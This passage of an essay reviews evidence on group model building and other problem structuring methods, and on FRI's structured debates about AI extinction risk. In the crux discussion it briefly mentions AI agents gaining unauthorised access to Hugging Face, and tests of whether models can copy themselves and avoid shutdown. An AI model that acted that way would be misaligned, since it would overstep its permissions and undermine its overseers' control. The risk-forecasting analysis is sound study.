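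People were also less willing to cooperate when the problem was more politically sensitive, and the failed project was the only highly sensitive one. Rouwette and colleagues suggest that success in a highly politicised organisation would be a particularly strong test of group model building, because one would least expect the method to work there. Of these six projects, the failed one came closest to such a test, though forced attendance may have contributed to its failure as much as politics did.

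With only six projects, a single failure can produce many of these patterns. If people who disliked a project gave it low marks for communication, ownership and consensus, the three would seem connected even if none affected the others. Akkermans and Vennix note that without the failed project, the scores for ownership and commitment would hardly have varied. They do not claim that their results generalise statistically, and the results are most useful as a warning against textbook claims that sound obvious.

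### Two groups in Las Vegas

None of those six projects had a comparison group. Dwyer and Stave found one in Las Vegas, where two groups began work independently in March 2004 on how local governments should manage the city's growth:

| | Community Growth Task Force | Land use, transport and air quality group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 citizens from seven interest areas | 12 to 15 staff from 11 local government bodies |
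| Method | Ordinary facilitation | Group model building |
| Facilitators | Two professionals | Dwyer and Stave |
| Meetings | 21 over 13 months | 42 over 18 months |
| Comments analysed | 1,657 | 1,112 |

Dwyer and Stave sorted the comments by whether they concerned the problem, its causes or possible solutions. In the task force, about 30 per cent concerned the problem, more than 40 per cent solutions and fewer than 5 per cent causes. One member recalled that "we kept mixing the problem and potential solutions in the same pot". The modelling group moved from the problem to its causes and then to solutions. Dwyer and Stave also rated the modelling group higher on every measure of how the groups worked and what they achieved, including consensus.

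The difference in what people talked about is clear, but it mainly shows that the group followed the procedure, because group model building requires people to draw causes. An ordinary facilitator could also set aside several meetings to discuss causes.

The ratings are harder to accept as evidence for the method. Dwyer and Stave judged the two groups similar at the start, with the task force slightly ahead on things like resources and clear roles. But the task force's members represented different interests, whereas the modelling group was made up of government staff, who may have found it easier to agree. The modelling group also met twice as often. Dwyer and Stave rated both groups after facilitating one of them. They followed a detailed protocol meant to give the same result whoever applied it, but they don't report that anyone independent applied it. They add that their findings are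 no reason to reject ordinary facilitation.

Alignment researchers could still learn from the task force. People who arrive with a preferred solution, such as a pause in AI development or a new safety test, may spend a year discussing solutions and hardly mention what causes the danger.

### A method in its context

The largest comparison, by Beierle and Cayford (2002), covers 239 cases of public participation. *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods* (Midgley, Cavana and colleagues, 2013) summarises it. Intensive processes such as mediation workshops did better than public meetings on a wide range of outcomes. PSMs are fairly intensive too, so Midgley and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about them, but they don't treat the result as strong evidence because Beierle and Cayford did not examine PSMs as a separate category. The result also can't show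 whether building a model adds anything beyond what the same number of hours with a good mediator would achieve. Organisers may also choose intensive processes when they have more money and more willing participants, and both would help any method.

Apart from researchers' habit of judging their own projects, Midgley and colleagues see a further difficulty. Success or failure comes from using a method in a particular context, so nobody can credit or blame the method alone. The same facilitator can use the same method twice and succeed only once. Their framework therefore has evaluators examine four things together, and the researcher's part in each:

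| Aspect | What to ask about the project | What to ask about the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Which people or issues did it leave out? What helped or hindered it? | How did the participants see the researcher? |
| Purposes | What did people want, openly or secretly? | What did the researcher want, and did people trust it? |
| Methods | What did the method assume? Could everyone take part? | What skills and preferences did the researcher bring? |
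| Outcomes | What plans or changes followed, including unexpected ones? | What did the researcher gain? |

If the foundation's shared office collapsed after a year, the framework would allow several explanations. The AI companies might have changed their policy, or one camp might have joined only to protect its grant. The facilitator might have favoured a method that left the companies out. But a facilitator could use the framework to blame the context for her own mistakes. Midgley and colleagues recognise this risk, and one of their safeguards is a questionnaire that lets participants give their own account.

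The questionnaire asks how useful the workshop was and what people liked or disliked. Another 14 questions cover what the workshop achieved and 13 cover what may have gone wrong, all answered on five-point scales. Open questions ask how participants saw the process from their own cultural viewpoints, and the last part collects details such as age and gender. The scaled questions draw on the literature on six methods, including SSM and strategic assumption surfacing and testing, and on advice from six experts. Midgley and colleagues tried the questionnaire on projects about a proposed dam, public drug injecting and forensic DNA, among others. They established that people would fill it in sensibly, but had not yet tested whether it measures what it should or gives consistent results. It also records only what people think at the end of the workshop day.

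The scaled questions stay the same from project to project, so that researchers can eventually pool the answers. More than 80 practitioners in 22 countries had agreed to help test the framework and questionnaire. Midgley and colleagues assume that differences in context will even out as cases accumulate, and that comparisons across many cases can then mostly leave out the detailed notes on context. This is too optimistic if practitioners choose different methods for different problems. Consider two invented methods, each used in 100 disputes:

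| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 48 of 100 |
| Method B | 56 of 80 succeed (70%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 62 of 100 |

Method A can do better than Method B in both easy and hard disputes and still look worse overall, if people use Method B mostly in easy disputes. Adding a thousand cases with the same mix would give the same misleading result. Researchers have to keep notes on the context of each dispute so they can compare similar ones.

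There may be few disputes like the one over alignment to compare it with. Franco observes in *Problem Structuring Methods as Intervention Tools* that people most commonly use PSMs with teams whose members answer to a common authority and mostly have the power to act on what they recommend. Rival AI laboratories and their critics have no common authority.

### The quarrel over evaluation

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence to collect. Some want standard measures and comparisons across many projects. Midgley and colleagues cite Rowe and Frewer, who evaluate public participation and argue that researchers should generalise as far as is practical, because the results of a single case are a poor guide to others. Standard measures also prevent a facilitator from deciding after a workshop what it was for.

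Others, including Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann, hold that a method should be judged by what the people in a particular setting think it achieved there. A standard score can hide what those people care about. If the takeover camp gives a workshop five out of five and the social camp gives it one, the average of three matches neither camp's view. Rowe and Frewer propose handling such differences with a single criterion, whether all parties find the method acceptable. Midgley and colleagues would instead judge the method separately against what each party wanted, which would at least show the foundation that one camp was unhappy.

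Tully and colleagues accept Checkland and Scholes's view that nobody can measure the value of a unique project. They conclude that the client has to decide whether to trust the consultant, because the consultant can't show beforehand what a PSM will be worth. This may work for a company with one chief executive, but the foundation's three camps might each trust a different consultant.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Checkland himself argued in 1981 that confidence in a method should grow as evidence accumulates from many different applications, which requires some comparison between them. Midgley and colleagues reject universal knowledge about methods because what counts as useful knowledge depends on people's purposes and practitioners keep changing the methods. But they also designed a questionnaire for comparing methods. Their argument is a good reason to state whose purposes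 a comparison serves and when it was made, but it doesn't rule comparison out.

Leroy White offered a middle position in *Evaluating problem-structuring methods* (2006). According to Midgley and colleagues, White thought the debate had become unhelpfully polarised, and proposed that researchers start with an important question and choose the evaluation method that would best answer it. Midgley and colleagues agree, but add that participants may refuse to cooperate if researchers put rigour ahead of relevance.

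The foundation could follow White's advice without settling the quarrel. It could ask the camps whether they can live with a shared office, and ask again a year later. To test whether they understand one another better, it could have each camp write out a rival's reasons before and after the workshop, and let the rival mark the answers. It would need a comparison with other groups to learn whether a causal map works better than a well-run meeting. But White's approach lets researchers choose the easy questions, and the published studies offer far more evidence on whether participants were satisfied than on whether they made better decisions.

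## Controlled experiments

An experimenter can give several groups the same task, let only some of them use a problem structuring method, and compare what they decide. If the task has a known best answer, the experimenter can score the decisions instead of relying on participants' opinions of the workshop. Such experiments are rare, and most used students. The one that scored decisions most directly found that groups decided no better with group model building than without it.

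### When each person knows only part of the answer

Suppose three trustees have to choose between grants A and B. All three know about both of A's advantages. B has three advantages, but each trustee knows about a different one. Each trustee therefore counts two advantages for A and one for B, and they choose A unanimously. If they pooled their knowledge, they would count three for B and two for A, and choose B.

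Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Effectiveness of Group Model Building in discovering hidden profiles in strategic decision-making* defines it as a situation in which each member has unique information and the group must pool it to choose the better option. Group model building should help when each person knows only part of a feedback loop, as the prison service and the judges did in the Dutch project.

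To find out whether the diagram itself makes a difference, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, used the case of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each participant played the manager of one department and had to combine information from several departments to discover the feedback loop behind the decline. There were four conditions:

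- The control participants received only the minutes of a meeting.
- Others drew their own causal loop diagram.
- Others received a finished diagram.
- The rest received a finished diagram and full information from the start.

The diagrams did not affect how much importance participants gave to the critical information, how well they understood the problem's structure, or how confident they were in their decisions.

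Among people who drew their own diagram, however, those who understood the structure better also gave more weight to the critical information and felt more confident. This correlation can appear without any change in the averages. If three people score 2, 4 and 6 for understanding, their confidence could be 2, 4 and 6 or 4, 4 and 4. The average confidence is the same, but confidence rises with understanding only in the first case. Drawing a diagram may therefore have helped people judge how far to trust their own answers, although the correlation could also have arisen because keen students scored higher on everything.

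The experiment found no average effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one. According to *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference abstract about the experiment, the participants were 93 third-year business students. If the conditions were equal in size, each had about 23. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two conditions reliably takes 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference between them in standard deviations. With 23 people in each, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.83 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

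The students also worked alone, as members of a fictitious group, so the experiment could test whether a diagram helps someone use scattered information, but not whether people share more information when they draw a diagram together.

### The facilitator or the model

The students in an earlier experiment did talk to one another. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues gave 26 groups of five an hour to work on the magazine's problem. They instructed each manager to promote their own department's interests, but also to work out the best policy for the magazine with the others. In 13 groups, a facilitator helped the students build a causal loop diagram. In the other 13, the student playing the president chaired an ordinary discussion.

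The researchers ran the decisions through an existing simulation of the magazine. The average financial result was −523 with group model building and −527 without it, a trivial difference given standard deviations of 157 and 236. They also used questionnaires to assess how carefully the group had reasoned, how creative it had been, how well everyone had taken part, how much it had relied on facts and how satisfied its members were. None of the seven predicted advantages appeared.

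On participation and team spirit, the ordinary meetings scored higher, 20.5 against 18.1. The researchers did not count this as a significant result because they used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. In a two-sided test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would have been about 2 per cent, but one such gap among seven comparisons is weak evidence that the method did harm.

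McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues suggest that an hour was too short. The modelling groups had to learn an unfamiliar procedure and may have had little time left to discuss what to do. The case also had only one major feedback loop, which might have been too hard for the students to reason about, or so easy that they didn't need a diagram.

The facilitators' experience mattered more than their presence. Three of the five had little experience and two had a moderate amount:

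| Who led the group | Careful reasoning | Participation and team spirit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student chair | 3.80 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| Facilitator with little experience | 3.46 | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Facilitator with moderate experience | 3.94 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

Each column has its own scale. The difference between experienced and inexperienced facilitators was statistically significant on all three. Groups with an inexperienced facilitator gave lower average ratings than groups with no facilitator. But the financial results hardly varied with experience, and with only five facilitators, the ratings could reflect their personalities. Experience varied only because the researchers needed enough facilitators on the day, not because they had planned to study it.

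This experiment changed two things at once, because the modelling groups had both a facilitator and a diagram. Let f be the effect of a facilitator alone, d the effect of a diagram alone and c any extra effect of combining them. The experiment measured only the total:

f + d + c

A total of zero could mean that neither the facilitator nor the diagram made any difference. It could also mean that the facilitator helped but the diagram took up time that the group needed for its decision. The later experiment with students working alone measured something close to the diagram's separate effect and found none, but a diagram may work differently in a group. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare groups with only a facilitator, only a diagram, both, and neither.

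Transcripts of 26 such discussions give some idea of what the facilitators contributed. Questions made up 34 per cent of what the facilitators said but only 13 per cent of what the student chairs said. Early in the session, the facilitators mostly asked for information or checked that they had understood and that everyone agreed. Later, they asked more questions that challenged people's thinking or suggested an idea. The chairs followed no clear pattern.

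Some of this difference probably comes from the facilitator's neutral role, since a chair with a stake in the outcome has less reason to ask what others think. But group model building also requires asking questions, such as whether one variable affects another and whether everyone accepts the link. The counts can't fully separate the effect of neutrality from the effect of the method, or show that the questions led to better decisions.

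In *Demystifying facilitation*, Yearworth and White (2017) used online group model building to study the facilitator's role. Online sessions could make it easier to run the missing comparison between groups with and without a facilitator, since software can give both the same diagram.

### Mixed methods, student workshops and confidence

Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira (2016), in *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes*, persuaded two organisations in Lisbon to each split their managers into two comparable groups that would work on the same real problem. Eight managers from a small hospitality firm discussed how to raise profits, and ten from a public waste office discussed how to meet a recycling target. In each organisation, one group used group model building throughout. The other began with a cognitive map, as in strategic options development and analysis (SODA),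 and then moved to a simulation. The same facilitator ran two workshops for each group.

The managers listed the three solutions they thought best, once beforehand and once afterward. Seven of the nine managers in the mixed-method groups replaced all three, compared with two of the eight in the group model building groups. But the managers who used only group model building were more committed to the final solution. Herrera and colleagues suspect that switching from one kind of diagram to another made the mixed-method groups feel less ownership of the result. Several members of those groups complained that things they had said were missing from the simulation.

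Replacing three proposals isn't necessarily an improvement, since a manager can give up a good idea for a bad one. The evidence on agreement was contradictory, as managers in the group model building groups reported more consensus but the mixed groups' proposals were more alike. The starting method may also have affected where people looked for solutions. The mixed groups looked more outside the organisation, for instance to expansion, while the others concentrated on what they controlled.

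Herrera and colleagues had only four groups and did not run statistical tests. The facilitator also knew group model building better than SODA, and no group held an ordinary meeting for comparison. The experiment can therefore suggest how the two methods differ, but not whether either is better than no method.

In *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, Lami and Tavella (2019) compared a self-organised workshop with one that used the strategic choice approach and one that used soft systems methodology. All the participants were master's students. Lami and Tavella found that the usefulness of the three approaches varied with the outcome. They call their design exploratory and quasi-experimental. Because there was only one workshop for each approach, differences in the results could equally be due to the participants.

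The most favourable result comes from Thaviphoke's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation on the Effectiveness of a Problem Structuring Method*. In a well-known exercise, 63 students ranked 15 items by their usefulness to the survivors of a winter plane crash in Minnesota. They worked in groups of three, and each member had different information. Some groups only talked, while others used one of two versions of SODA with ready-made cognitive maps. Afterwards, the students who used SODA reported more confidence in solving the problem, based on their answers to 11 questions.

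Thaviphoke treats this confidence as a sign that the group had reached a consensus. That inference is doubtful because three people can each be confident of a different answer. The exercise comes with an expert ranking for scoring each group, but Thaviphoke did not assess decision quality, arguing that messy problems have no absolute solution. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

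There were also fewer independent observations than 63, because students in the same group influence one another. If m is the size of a group and ρ is the share of the variation in confidence that lies between groups, then n students are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.5, the 63 students would count as 63/2, or about 32.

### Two shortcuts in Rotterdam

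In 2013, the city of Rotterdam was cutting its budget, and officials in its strategy department wanted to know how far they could reduce spending on waste collection and street cleaning before the city went into a downward spiral. They had little time, because elections were approaching. Gerrits and Vaandrager (2017), in *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker*, used the project to test two shortcuts. The first was to have officials, rather than the researchers, build the preliminary model. The second was to form the group from 17 people in one department, who would interview a wide range of others to make up for their similarity.

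Most officials interviewed close colleagues. One explained that "all the knowledge needed is already present in the organization". Few officials drew a model, and most of those who tried did so incorrectly. The combined model had large gaps, for example on how the city could change residents' attitudes to litter, and participants spent most of the second session filling them. At the third session, the strategists stressed that they had wanted a control panel for steering the whole city through the cuts. The city then cancelled the project.

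Gerrits and Vaandrager conclude that the shortcuts had a negative effect and advise against them. Their account makes this plausible, especially for the like-minded group, since people who think they already know enough are unlikely to look for someone who disagrees. But they call the project a field experiment even though no other group in Rotterdam used the full method. They also mention a power struggle, constant reorganisation and officials too cynical to care about the result, any of which could have ruined a full-length project too.

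| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine, working alone | 93 students | Diagrams or meeting notes | No effect on weight given to key information, understanding or confidence | No real group |
| Magazine, in groups | 130 students | Group model building or a chaired meeting | Decisions and ratings no better; ratings higher with more experienced facilitators | One hour with an unfamiliar method |
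| Lisbon | 18 managers | Group model building or SODA with simulation | More changed proposals with the mixture, more commitment without it | Four groups, no ordinary meeting |
| Master's workshops | Students | Two PSMs or self-organisation | Usefulness varied with the outcome | One workshop per approach |
| Winter survival | 63 students | SODA or discussion | More confidence with SODA | Decision quality not studied |
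| Rotterdam | 17 officials | Two shortcuts, no control group | Poor model, project cancelled | Many other possible causes |

### People with nothing at stake

The students had nothing at stake when they argued in a classroom about a magazine's profits. Herrera and colleagues cite Midgley and colleagues, who hold that the validity of such results depends heavily on how engaged the participants are with the issue. The students may have had so little to fight over that the facilitators had no conflict to manage. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much group model building can help people in real conflict.

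Low stakes could also make a method look better than it is. Students in a hidden-profile experiment may fail to mention a fact because they forget it or think it unimportant, and a diagram might remind them to bring it up. But a manager may keep quiet because the fact would cost her department money, and a diagram gives her no reason to mention it.

The main argument for experiments is that field reports can't isolate causes. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues point out that comparing real projects gives valid results only if the projects are alike in everything except what is being studied. Real projects seldom are, and facilitators adapt the method to each one. A group may also do better merely because it got special attention, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

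Both arguments are sound. The student experiments had low stakes, which is a reason to doubt that they disprove the benefits of group model building, but not evidence that those benefits exist. The claim that building a diagram improves decisions still needs a test that could disprove it.

The Lisbon experiment shows that such a test can use managers with a real problem instead of students. Earlier researchers had thought it unlikely that such managers would agree to split up and try different methods. Herrera and colleagues were able to arrange this because the organisations' leaders were curious about the methods and had worked with one of the researchers before. A foundation with several grant panels could run a similar test by giving some panels a facilitator and a diagram, and others an ordinary chairperson.

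### What could carry over to disputes about AI

Findings about how people handle information are the most likely to apply to AI experts. An engineer may know how a model failed a test, and a social scientist may know how employers use it. The experiments give no reason to expect that a diagram alone will combine what they know. An expert who has studied the subject for years may get more out of a diagram than a student with an hour, but nobody has shown this.

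The tentative results on facilitators suggest that a foundation should look for an experienced one before deciding which diagram to use. If it wants to start with cognitive maps and end with a simulation, the Lisbon managers' complaints are a reason to let participants help translate the maps into the simulation. What happened in Rotterdam suggests caution about holding a workshop for researchers from one camp who promise to consult the others.

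Participants' higher confidence would be a poor measure of success for a workshop on AI risk. Researchers who leave more certain that a safeguard works, without having learned anything about it, could be more dangerous than before.

The findings on commitment are much harder to apply to alignment disputes, because the managers in each Lisbon group shared an employer, while alignment researchers often work for different ones. An AI company's employee may also know about a failed safety test but be forbidden to mention it, and no facilitator can resolve that kind of hidden profile.

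The magazine experiment also used a simulation to score the decisions. No existing simulation can show which camp is right about an AI takeover, but experimenters could know the answers to some narrower questions. Researchers could plant an objective in a model, divide the clues among teams with one member from each of the three camps, and see which teams identify the objective. Some teams would have a facilitator, some a diagram, some both and some neither.

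By the same rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between any two of these conditions would take 25 teams in each (16/0.64). That makes 100 teams and 300 specialists, which is a lot to recruit. The experiment would show whether a facilitator or a diagram helps rival experts pool their evidence, but not whether they would then agree on how to spend $12 million.

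## Structured debates already held about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, has twice brought together people who disagree about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Unlike the students in the earlier experiments, these participants care a great deal about the question.

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. The forecasters had incentives to share persuasive arguments but hardly changed one another's views, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 FRI report on the second project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human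 extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. The experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, according to research cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). A follow-up from September 2025, mentioned in You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

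These misses are only a weak reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so several wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. The AI experts also underestimated that pace. A forecaster who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

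### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. The results appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes the usual form, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Nobody can run such a test of what AI will do by 2100, so FRI asked the participants to look for cruxes, mostly events whose occurrence or non-occurrence by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100.

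Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had all taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

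The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, so the project was a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case would persuade the concerned group.

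The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

| | Median, before → after | Mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% → 0.12% | 0.54% → 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% → 20% | 28.4% → 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would probably have noticed without the project.

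Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists mostly matched. For example, concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard and distrust theoretical arguments without real examples. Sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants consider alignment technically difficult and expect competition to make developers careless.

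A reader of FRI's summary pointed out one important omission from the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list. The concerned group's own version began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics left this out, although their own main argument was the parallel claim that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

Suppose five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If instead five things must all go right for humanity to survive, the chance of survival is about 3 per cent and the chance of extinction is about 97 per cent. Two people can therefore give every step a 50 per cent chance and still reach very different estimates, because they assume different default outcomes. The sceptics could repeat many of the concerned group's arguments without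 noticing this difference.

FRI also didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some complained of being misunderstood. Letting each group grade the other's summaries of its views would have been a harder test.

### How the organisers scored a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI selected 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

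For each crux C, participants estimated how likely C was, and how likely the catastrophe U would be if C happened. The organisers then worked out the chance of catastrophe if C did not happen, using the rule that the two cases must average out to the participant's overall forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

In one of FRI's examples, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her forecast to 28 per cent. If it does not, her forecast must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7 per cent.

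The first score, "value of information", is the amount by which she can expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is greatest when p is 50 per cent and zero when p is 0 or 100 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, her current uncertainty is 0.2173. Her average uncertainty across the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2128. The difference is 0.0045, or about 2 per cent of her current uncertainty. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of her uncertainty.

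A score of 2 per cent was good for this project. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the best for the concerned group scored 2.4 per cent. It asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and the median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer. The best question for the sceptics scored 1.2 per cent and asked whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves.

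Some questions that people often argue about scored zero for the median member of each group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

The second score, "value of discrimination", measures how far an answer would bring two people together. The best crux on this score concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild"? FRI illustrates the calculation with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

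| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If testers found the abilities, the two would both worry more, and the gap between them would widen. The gap would narrow only if testers found nothing, because Yael would then worry less.

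To get a single figure, FRI combined the pair's probabilities for the crux into one of 22.17 per cent. The expected gap is then:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than now. FRI instead measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35 per cent. The project's best-known result, that one of its top cruxes would close about 5 per cent of the gap, comes from this figure.

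Even this small reduction depends on combining the two probabilities. With Blake's 15 per cent, the expected gap is 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, it is 22.7, the same as today, because consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction on average. If Yael expected to become less worried, that expectation should already have lowered Yael's forecast.

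The answer to a single question can greatly reduce a large disagreement, as an example in FRI's full report shows. Alice sees a 1 per cent chance of extinction and Bob sees a 40 per cent chance. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes an economic boom by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. But Alice gives the boom a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. Once they knew whether the boom had happened, they would almost agree. FRI therefore goes too far when it suggests in its summary that such a question is unlikely to exist because, if it did, the people involved would already disagree less.

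A strong crux is possible when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean for the risk. The 22 participants found no such question about the years to 2030. They also disagreed about what very rapid economic growth by 2070 would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some would take such growth as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

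### The crux about dangerous abilities

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. It resolves by 31 December 2030. Events since 2023 bear on it but may not answer it. For instance, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they showed that AI agents can gain unauthorised access to computers. But the question requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities, and a break-in alone doesn't show that a model can copy itself and survive attempts to switch it off.

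The wording of the criteria may also cause trouble. One reader of FRI's summary found them confusing and noted that one version of the copying test would be much harder than the other criteria for a leading model, because such a model depends on specialised hardware. Humans would need a team of engineers for the same task.

Participants could still disagree about what even a clear "yes" meant. One sceptic said that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried, because testers would have proved good enough to catch the problem in time. Others said they would be more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they had expected. Before 2030, METR and FRI could usefully get both groups to agree on what would count as a borderline result.

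### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when FRI, at a participant's suggestion, asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
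| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The figures are medians for each row, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100 per cent. Over the whole period, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of disaster and the concerned group 40 per cent. They disagreed mostly about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450, though three sceptics said this would never happen.

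Some of the agreement comes from the wider definition rather than the longer period. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times the sceptics' for the wider set of outcomes by the same date. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and Rosenberg and colleagues stress that most evidence on forecasting skill covers two years or less.

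The result is still useful because it shows that the participants disagreed largely about how soon AI would be dangerous, and about whether the danger is extinction or something less final, although they had apparently been arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Several sceptics called a 1 per cent risk high. One said that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

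### A map, a lecture and a workshop

Other projects have tried to clarify the debate without asking opponents to debate each other. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large map of the hypotheses and disagreements in debates about AI catastrophe. The map extends a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and covers the paths to highly capable AI, how fast its abilities might grow, how it might acquire its own goals, and which research could help.

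An arrow from A to B on this map means that learning about A should change someone's estimate of B. One chain starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent. This affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, and therefore how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the danger is small can look for the step where they disagree with someone who thinks it is large.

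The map can't contain loops, such as two developers each cutting testing in response to the other, because its software calculates probabilities in one direction. Turning the map into numbers also takes a lot of judgement. If a hypothesis depends on three yes-or-no questions, an expert may have to give eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter from a later project, uses MTAIR's limitations to argue for automating such work. Automation could keep a map up to date, but the people in the dispute would be even less involved in building it.

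An evening event at Harvard in March 2026 changed more minds than FRI's eight-week project had. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. The mean, which is less sensitive to the survey's wide answer bands, rose by six percentage points.

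| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the expert row shows little else. Before the event, people gave similar estimates however much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew more tended to give lower estimates, so the event created a disagreement between more and less knowledgeable members of the audience.

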